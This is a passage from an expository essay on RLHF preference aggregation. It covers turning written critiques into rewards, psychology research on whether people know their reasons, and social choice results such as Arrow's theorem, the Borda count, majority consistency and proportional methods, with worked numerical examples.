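The formula weights all points equally. A critique that covers three of four points and omits the last scores 0.86, whether the omitted point was a dangerous dose or a dull title. Getting a point wrong sensibly lowers the score more than leaving it out, but the size of that penalty comes from a formula for judging search engines, not from annotators. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes a reward that averages six scores for the critique itself, among them how specific, faithful and constructive it is. High scores for being specific and constructive can therefore offset a low score for faithfulness, the same trade-off that causes trouble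 in weighted rubrics.

Critiques can also be written after the score. *MuseCritic* (2026), which judges songs, was trained on comments that Gemini wrote to match experts' average ratings. Such comments may describe a song well, but they can't show why the experts gave those ratings.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects to the last step in most of these methods, which discards the text and keeps a number. It proposes training directly on responses and the mixed feedback they received, then relying on the model's command of language to produce responses that would earn purely positive feedback, much as image generators combine captions they have seen to draw a banana surfing. This training method removes the score, but if one critic wants bluntness and another wants warmth, someone still has to specify which critic the ideal response should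 please.

### One critique, two scores

Suppose an annotator writes this about reply X:

> It's right about the ending, and the writer needs to hear that. But it's far too long, and the line about the dialogue would sting.

Cara and Dan each write instructions for turning critiques into scores. Both find one strength and two faults. Cara gives every point the same weight, but Dan takes "needs to hear that" to mean that the ending matters most, so he gives it three times the weight.

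| Point in the critique | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the ending | +1 | +3 |
| Far too long | −1 | −1 |
| One line would sting | −1 | −1 |
| Score for X | −1 | +1 |

The annotator writes that reply Y is kind and a good length but never mentions the ending. Y scores +1 under Cara's instructions and −1 under Dan's. If $\beta$ is 1 and X and Y start out equally likely, training on Cara's scores makes Y about seven times as likely as X, while training on Dan's makes X about seven times as likely as Y.

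Cara's and Dan's readings are both consistent with the critique. Cara could point out that "far too long" is strong language and that her weights add nothing the annotator didn't write. Dan could reply that equal weights are also a choice, and that by choosing them Cara ignores the only remark about importance in the text. A third reader might treat the ending as a requirement and give Y no credit. If the annotator had chosen between X and Y, she would have settled the question herself, though without saying why.

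In practice, Cara and Dan are usually language models following a short prompt. The Alibaba researchers, for example, used a model to distinguish "core" arguments from nitpicking, so how the model made that distinction became part of the reward. Human checks like the one in *RLBFF* wouldn't catch the difference between Cara and Dan, because both extracted the same points.

### Whether people know their reasons

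Rewarding a model for giving the same reasons as people assumes that people know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that they often don't. In one study, passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and explain their judgments by guessing what would plausibly have caused them. An annotator who favors whichever reply is on the left could likewise sincerely say they chose it for its clarity. Some people in Wu's experiment also sincerely defended swapped choices as their own.

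The strong version of this claim hasn't held up well. Critics reanalyzed data from a related study and found clear evidence that participants knew something about what had influenced them. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later questioned what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a mental process and argued that it is hard to devise clear tests of whether people have access to one. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far.

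Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats a dispute involving K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon over people's reports of their own thinking as typical of how polarized the subject had become. Ericsson and Simon held that people can accurately report what they are thinking during a task, but that their later explanations of why they did something are less reliable. This suggests asking annotators to comment as they read rather than to explain their choice afterward.

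A critique can also be useful when it misidentifies why the annotator disliked the reply. If she writes "The reply misstates the deadline," anyone can check that, whether or not the deadline was what put her off. "The tone felt cold" is harder to check because the main evidence is her own reaction, so critiques of tone depend much more on introspection than critiques of accuracy do.

#### Whether giving reasons makes judgment worse

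Writing a critique might also change the judgment. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings, with an average correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.55 for the others. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analyzing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while going through many attributes makes the options seem more alike. The second effect would be a problem for attribute ratings as well as critiques.

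One objection is that a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after giving reasons isn't harmful in itself and might even make the attitude better informed. They tested for harm without relying on experts. Students chose a poster to take home, and weeks later, those who had analyzed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their choice.

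The effect also depends on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found it again when people judged how much students would like some advertisements, but giving reasons made people more accurate when they estimated factual quantities.

None of these experiments used AI responses, but they suggest that writing a critique will help an annotator who is checking a medical answer and may mislead one who is judging whether a poem is moving. She may praise a poem's rhyme scheme because it's easy to describe, then talk herself into preferring that poem. A developer could have her choose first and write afterward, which keeps the writing from influencing her choice but makes the critique more of a reconstruction of her reasons. Assigning the order at random would show how much writing first changes what people choose.

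### Asking for the values behind a judgment

A critique of one reply may not show what its author would want in the next case. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people directly about their values in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place that allows for intimacy reflects a value, while needing the place to be open is only a requirement.

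Moral graph elicitation begins with a chatbot interview. In a study of the method, 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, each discussed how an AI model should respond in one of three cases, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. If a participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when the participant had acted on it. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" that the participant could edit. One card includes helping the girl find people in her life with more experience who could offer perspective. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

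Next, participants read stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

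This method also makes some of the assumptions of simpler formats. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a web search algorithm that passes support along chains of arrows, so they had to assume some transitivity. They found only one small cycle and ignored its arrows. But 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and a graph with 100 arrows covers so few of them that cycles are unlikely to appear.

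GPT-4 also had a great deal of influence. It conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and proposed which value might be wiser. It then wrote stories meant to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. A control group that read stories with the change reversed would help show the size of this effect.

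Participants endorsed values from other people's cases about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to offer much guidance in any particular situation. Training a model on the graph, which the researchers leave to later work, would help settle this.

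### From elicitation to interpretation

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a dilemma in *Axiomatic Choice*. Restricting feedback to a fixed format, such as rankings of a set list of options, may leave out some of what people care about. But if people can write anything, the developer has to decide how to interpret the text for training, including whether a complaint should change the reward or become a hard constraint.

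One proposal is to translate what people say into formal statements called axioms. A decision consists of the situation $x$, the rule $f$ that someone applies to it, and the outcome $y = f(x)$. An axiom divides all possible decisions into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. It may concern only the outcome ("the reply must mention the ending") or the rule ("the model should treat every writer the same way, famous or not"). A reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so it can enforce requirements on that pair but can't check which rule produced the response.

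Abramowitz and Mattei prove that this can matter even when an axiom settles the right outcome in every case. Suppose someone wants medical answers from an adviser who is always frank, and comments on stories from an adviser who is always gentle. A single model that is frank about medicine and gentle about stories gives exactly the replies she wants, but it violates her axiom every time because it is neither of those advisers. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Few annotators have such elaborate wishes, but many people care whether an adviser is frank on principle or only when it suits the listener.

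The framework makes an interpretation precise enough for other people to dispute, but someone still has to supply the interpretation by translating "the writer needs to hear that" into an axiom. An axiom alone also can't express that one violation is worse than another, because a decision either obeys it or violates it.

Free text still has an advantage because it records the annotator's reasons, which no one can recover from a click. If Cara's weights turn out to be wrong, the developer can go back to the critique and apply Dan's. Keeping the original text and publishing the instructions for interpreting it would let outsiders test how much the scores depend on the interpreter. The developer could also tell the annotator that her critiques were scored as favoring Y over X and ask whether she agrees. This would be another pairwise comparison, but she could explain what the developer got wrong.

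## Combining answers from many people

Suppose three annotators judge the replies to the user with the short story. The first looks only at accuracy and ranks the replies X, Z, Y. The second looks only at kindness and ranks them Y, X, Z. The third looks only at brevity and ranks them Z, Y, X. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three prefer X to Z, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer Y to X.

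Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. The majority preferences form the same kind of cycle as those of the single annotator who preferred whichever reply won on more attributes. But asking people to reconsider wouldn't help here, because each person's answers are already consistent.

Each format is a kind of ballot. A pairwise comparison is a vote in a two-candidate election, and a best-of-k choice is a ballot with one mark. A ranking is a ranked ballot, a rating is a score sheet, and a thumbs-up is an approval vote. In this example, the replies tie under every format. Each reply wins one pairwise contest and loses one, is one annotator's first choice, and has an average attribute score of 2.

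### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take everyone's ranking and return one collective ranking, possibly with ties. It has four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a complete and transitive result whatever rankings people submit.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
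- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

With at least three options and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions. The third, independence of irrelevant alternatives, shares its name with the assumption behind Luce's choice rule, but Luce's assumption is about the odds of choosing one option over another, while Arrow's condition is about the collective ranking.

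A simplified case shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the rule treats all annotators alike and all replies alike. By independence, it must then settle every two-to-one split in the same way. If the majority always wins, the example above produces a circle, which isn't a ranking, and if the minority always wins, it produces the same circle in reverse. The only other possibility is to call every two-to-one split a tie. But suppose the three annotators' rankings are X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; and Y, X, Z. X and Y split two to one, and so do Y and Z, so X ties with Y and Y ties with Z. X must then tie with Z, although all three annotators prefer X. Arrow's proof is more general, since it doesn't require the rule to treat everyone alike, only to have no dictator.

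Every voting rule therefore gives up at least one condition. Majority rule works if people's rankings have enough structure. For example, majorities can't form a cycle if replies differ only in bluntness and each annotator likes a reply less the further it is from her ideal bluntness. The three annotators above judge by different attributes, so their rankings lack this structure.

### What comparable scores allow

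Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Ratings also record how much each person prefers one option to another, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains as long as nobody can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

If gaps between scores are comparable across people, a developer can add up the scores. The sum satisfies the counterparts of all four conditions, and it ranks X against Y using only their scores. If only the levels are comparable, Ana's 3 means less approval than Ben's 4, but the steps between ratings may differ in size. The developer can then favor the reply whose lowest rating is highest.

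Suppose the annotator who wants accuracy gives X a 7, Z a 4 and Y a 1. The annotator who wants kindness gives Y a 5, X a 4 and Z a 3, and the one who wants brevity gives Z a 5, Y a 4 and X a 3. X wins with 14 points, against 12 for Z and 10 for Y. This breaks the tie fairly only if the first annotator's wider range reflects stronger feelings and not her way of using the scale. Independence also fails if people stretch their ratings to fill the scale on each screen, since adding or removing a reply then changes the other replies' scores.

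The format therefore limits which combining rules a developer can use.

| Format | Combining rules it supports |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Majority contests and average win rates |
| Best choice from the full list | Most first choices, or a lottery weighted by first choices |
| Full rankings | All of the above, and runoffs |
| Ratings | Total score or lowest score, if people's scales are comparable |
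| Critiques | None until someone turns the text into another kind of ballot |

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's pooled comparisons has chosen a voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores produce this ranking if each response's score can take any value and every pair of responses is equally common in the data.

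The proof is short. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, so

$$B(y) = \operatorname*{average}_{z}\; \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

where $z$ runs over all the responses and a response ties with itself. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

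The reply that most people like best can lose under the Borda count. Suppose 60 annotators care only about accuracy and rank three replies X, Z, Y from best to worst, while 40 care only about brevity and rank them Z, Y, X. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, Z beats X by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 annotators ranked X first.

| Reply | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Total | Bradley–Terry score |
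|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | – | 0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Z | 40% | 100% | – | 1.4 | 1.55 |

X is the first choice of 60% of annotators, so it beats both other replies, but the model ranks Z first. It predicts that Z beats X 58% of the time, although Z wins only 40% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the replies start out equally likely, the trained model writes Z about 21 times as often as X.

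The outcome depends on Y, which is nobody's first choice. If the developer removes Y from the data, X leads Z again. The Borda count can violate Arrow's independence condition in this way even when no answers are near-duplicates.

Z may still be the better reply to send, since 40 annotators rank X last and nobody ranks Z last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses, which helps compromises and hurts polarizing responses, and they report the long-standing complaint that it rewards blandness. If the attribute scores measure how satisfied each annotator is, Z averages 2.4 and X averages 2.2, so the Borda count picked the more satisfying reply. But suppose the 60 annotators who rank X first value X at 10, Z at 1 and Y at 0, while the 40 who rank X last value Z at 2, Y at 1 and X at 0. X then averages 6 and Z only 1.4. Every annotator would answer every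 comparison the same way in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the Borda count in effect replaces how much each person likes a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking, so strong feelings count for little more than mild ones. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking agrees with average satisfaction when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Grant information doesn't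 meet that condition because it matters a great deal to a few people.

#### Strategic answers

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose the 60 who want accuracy claim to prefer Y, the reply they like least, to Z. Z's total falls to 0.8 and Y's rises to 1.0, so their favorite, X, wins with 1.2. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that under any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible ones, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter always decides the result. Paid annotators who judge scattered prompts probably have little reason to try this, but organized users with a thumbs-down button might.

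#### Mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling answers to two different questions. In Anthropic's published data, annotators chose the more helpful response in about half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. The combined data had no labels showing which question each annotator had answered. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and separately on ordinary prompts to measure helpfulness.

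| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model still prefers the harmful response a quarter of the time, even though half its data came from people judging harm. The last two rows use the researchers' method, which estimates a probability distribution of scores for each response. The distribution widens when annotators judge by different standards. The response itself explained 41% of the variation in the combined data, compared with 63% and 53% in the separate halves. Training on the low end of the distribution (the 1st percentile) roughly halved the preference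 for harmful responses but lowered helpfulness by two points.

These results show that pooling hides a conflict between standards, but they don't isolate the effect of the Borda count. The 25% rate lies between those of the two separate models, and many other ways of combining the labels could have produced it. Using the low end is also a choice about values, since it gives something close to a veto to the standard on which a response scores lowest. That seems right for harm but would be a poor way to choose between a detailed reply and a brief one.

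### Majority consistency with one label per pair

In the 60–40 example, X beats every other reply by majority, which makes it a Condorcet winner. A rule that always ranks such a winner first is Condorcet consistent. Pairwise majority consistency is a stronger requirement, under which the rule must return the ranking formed by the majority preferences whenever they form one. The Borda count fails both requirements, which seems hard to reconcile with how well RLHF works.

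In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that developers rarely collect the data the criticism assumes. Usually at most one person labels each pair, so the recorded win rate is 0 or 100%. Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data does satisfy both requirements.

This is true of the recorded answers, but with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person. Suppose a different random annotator from the 60–40 population judges each of the three pairs. X wins both its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Z wins both of its contests 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the answers form a cycle. So Z is more likely than X to come first, even though the model fits the data perfectly. But reward models learn from many similar prompts at once. If hundreds of prompts each have one label on a pair like X and Z, a model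 that treats them alike is again fitted to a 60–40 split, and the Borda result returns.

The second proposal from Xiao and colleagues addresses this. When several people label a pair, the developer can record only the majority's choice and then fit the model. This implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and X comes first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already take majority votes, though usually to remove noise. But a majority vote records a 51–49 split the same way as a unanimous choice, so training moves the model away from the choice of a minority of 49 as strongly as from that of a single careless annotator.

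### Responses that everyone likes less

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers D to C, D does at least as well as C against every other response and also beats C, so D has a higher average win rate. This guarantee can fail when the scores that responses can receive are restricted.

Real reward models compute a score from features of the text, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This resembles adding a new output layer to a language model and training only that layer. They prove that for Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar losses, there are cases where everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks them the other way around.

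For example, suppose the model's only inputs are how detailed and how warm a reply is. Two thirds of annotators value detail and warmth equally, so they prefer the reply with the higher sum of the two. The other third want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Each annotator judges all six pairs of replies.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Order for two thirds | Order for one third | Fitted score |
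|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 40 | 1st | 4th | 0.87 |
| B | 21 | 0 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.41 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 3rd | 1st | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the model gives C the higher score. The best-fitting weights are about 0.020 per point of detail and 0.001 per point of warmth. They are determined mostly by pairs that include A or B, which differ from the other replies by 20 points or more. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit, and giving warmth enough weight to put D ahead would make the other predictions worse. The model also fails pairwise majority consistency, because the majority ranks the replies A, B, D, C.

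Ge and colleagues show that a majority vote doesn't solve this, because any weighted-sum rule that uses only the majority's choice for each pair must sometimes violate unanimity. They offer a different rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, picking for each position the response with the highest Copeland score that some weighted sum could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. Finding this ranking requires a search over rankings instead of ordinary training.

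#### Attempts to restore unanimity

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that using a more flexible model does not fully solve the problem. Unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their weights. The failures take more responses to construct as the model gets more flexible, rising in the paper's polynomial example from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

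They also find a condition on the data that restores unanimity for weighted sums. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows are spread evenly across all directions and have equal lengths, the fitted model ranks responses consistently with any unanimous preference, even on pairs nobody compared. An even spread isn't enough if the lengths vary, and majority consistency can fail even when both parts of the condition hold. In the example above, the arrow between C and D is about 2 units long and the one between C and A is about 57. Rescaling all six arrows to the same length before fitting the model puts D above C. No developer could cover every direction evenly in a space with thousands of features, but rescaling takes little computation and seems worth trying.

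Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is worse than another on all three could then get the higher reward, which can't happen when a developer adds up attribute scores with positive weights.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the conditions on the data and give each response its own correction:

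$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y$$

Here $x_y$ is the list of features, $\theta$ holds the weights and $\varepsilon_y$ is the correction. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough majority preferences to break them. In the example above, D needs a correction of slightly more than 0.02 if the weights stay the same.

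However, there is no correction for new responses, which reinforcement learning works by generating. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalizes mistakes the weighted sum makes without the correction. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, it violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, but most of the violations remained.

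### How often majorities form cycles

Majority consistency requires nothing when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so its value depends on how common these cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no pair is tied, a reward model can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no such cycle.

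With three responses, cycles are rare. If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations form a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues tried random mixes of the six rankings in a large population and got about 6%. But as the number of responses $n$ grows, the probability that there is a cycle somewhere is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it rapidly approaches 1. This holds for three or more annotators who choose rankings at random, and also for annotators who follow Luce's rule with weights that stay within fixed limits. With three annotators, the probability that some response beats all the others shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

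Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models can't fully capture human preferences is stronger than their assumptions support. If everyone ranks at random, the population as a whole is evenly split on every pair. If people follow Luce's rule, the population as a whole prefers the response with the higher weight, so its preferences can't form a cycle. The cycles in these models therefore come from asking a limited number of annotators about many responses of similar quality. They are a problem for a developer who has only those annotators' answers, but they don't show that the public's preferences are circular. A cycle among the worst of a hundred responses also matters little if everyone agrees on the best one.

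Real populations can have cyclic preferences too, as in the example with three attributes. Measuring how often this happens when people judge AI responses requires several annotators per pair, and most developers use only one.

### How much welfare ordinal answers can lose

Even when a majority favorite exists, choosing it may leave people less satisfied on average than another option would. Social choice theorists measure this loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a rule produces, in the worst case consistent with people's answers. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

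Suppose a chatbot can tell students about either Pell Grants or essay writing. For 30% of students, the grant information is worth 1 and the essay advice 0. For the other 70%, the essay advice is worth 0.1 and the grant information 0. Each student picks one option over the other with probability $\sigma(\eta \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference in value between the options and $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If $\eta$ is 10, students in the larger group pick the essay advice 73% of the time, and those in the smaller group almost never do. The essay advice therefore wins 51% of the votes, even though its average value across all students is 0.07, compared with 0.30 for the grant information.

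Halpern and colleagues report general bounds that Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025. The bounds apply when each person's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and each annotator makes one comparison.

| Combining rule | Worst-case distortion when $\eta$ is large |
|---|---|
| Any rule | At least about $\eta/2$ |
| Bradley–Terry and RLHF, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model | At least about $\eta$, and at most on the order of $\eta^2$ |
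| Nash learning from human feedback | At most about $\eta/2$ |

Nash learning, which looks for responses that no rival would beat more than half the time, is therefore about as good as any rule can be on this measure. The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices are the only sign of a weak preference in comparison data. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, a utility gap of 0.1 looks the same as a gap of 1.

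These are worst cases, and the loss on ordinary prompts may be much smaller. The measure also assumes that one person's satisfaction of 1 equals anyone else's. A developer who rejects that assumption can't say that the essay advice was the wrong choice, only that a majority wanted it.

### Groups that pairs can't reveal

A developer who knew that 30% of students needed the grant information could treat them separately. Pooled pairwise comparisons generally can't show that such a group exists. Consider two populations:

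- In the first, half the people rank the replies X, Z, Y and half rank them Y, Z, X.
- In the second, half rank them Z, X, Y and half rank them Y, X, Z.

Every pair of options splits 50–50 in both populations. But the compromise in the first population is Z, which is everyone's second choice, while in the second it is X. The same data could also come from people who don't care and flip a coin each time.

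Asking people to pick the best of three responses distinguishes the two populations, because the votes split evenly between X and Y in the first and between Z and Y in the second. Rankings of three or more responses also reveal the groups, and Raheja and Pochhi say rankings are necessary for this. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough if the developer records which comparisons came from the same person. For example, everyone who picks X over Z also picks Z over Y in the first population, while nobody makes both choices in the second.

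Pooled pairs lack a link between different answers from the same person. A ranking provides that link automatically, and recording an annotator ID with each comparison can provide it with almost no extra work. A developer who deletes the IDs loses the link permanently.

A developer who can identify the groups still has to choose a rule for combining their satisfaction. Suppose one reply gives everyone a satisfaction of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding satisfactions ranks the replies equally, since both average 2. Multiplying them, a rule known as Nash welfare, favors the first reply, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

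Developers can also train several reward models instead of reducing the groups to one score. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into clusters and train a reward model for each cluster. A related method fits a small set of reward models that together reproduce how annotators split on each pair, without clustering the annotators. The system could then show a user several replies, or use the reward model that best matches what the user asked for.

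### Proportional methods

Another way to handle disagreement is to give each group a share of the replies that matches its size. If 60% of people like X best and 40% like Z best, the model would write X 60% of the time and Z 40% of the time. Voting theorists call this a random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking a voter at random and using that voter's favorite. It requires people's first choices, which best-of-k questions record but pairwise comparisons don't.

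Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that pairs at least limit how large each group can be. Anyone whose favorite is $y$ picks $y$ over every rival, so the group can't be larger than $y$'s lowest win rate:

$$u(y) = \min_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

Their method produces each reply $y$ with probability proportional to $u(y)$. In the 60–40 example, $u$ is 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Z and 0 for Y, so the method matches the group sizes exactly. In the three-attribute cycle, it gives each reply a third, which is also right. It does less well in the two populations where every pair splits evenly, because $u$ is 0.5 for all three replies. Each reply therefore gets a third, including the one that nobody ranks first, and each of the two groups gets only two thirds of its proportional share.

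Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. In the 60–40 example, Condorcet consistency requires the model to write X every time, but even a weak form of proportionality requires it to write Z sometimes. Kim and colleagues include a setting that can be adjusted gradually from one to the other.

A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. A model trained by ordinary RLHF or Nash learning beat a random recommendation about 77 to 78% of the time but never recommended some people's favorites. The proportional method beat a random recommendation only 60% of the time, but it recommended every group's favorite at least 49% as often as the group's size warranted. A version of the proportional method was also harder to manipulate. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise its favorite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, about 1 under Nash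 learning, and less than 0.1 under this version.

On a small language model, the differences were less clear. When groups preferred different styles, the least-served group got 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO, and the win rate was less than a percentage point lower. When groups differed in expertise, the share was 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses in both tests, so neither test involved disagreement between people.

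Proportional methods suit matters of taste better than matters of fact. If 10% of annotators prefer a wrong answer about a medicine, 10% of patients shouldn't get it. Even for taste, a lottery doesn't match replies to the people who want them. If 60% of users prefer X and 40% prefer Z, as the annotators did, always sending X gives 60% of users their favorite. Sending X 60% of the time and Z 40% of the time gives only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, their favorite. The lottery spreads disappointment more evenly between the two groups, but slightly more users are disappointed overall. Asking users which kind of reply they want could do better than either method, since each group could then get the reply it prefers.
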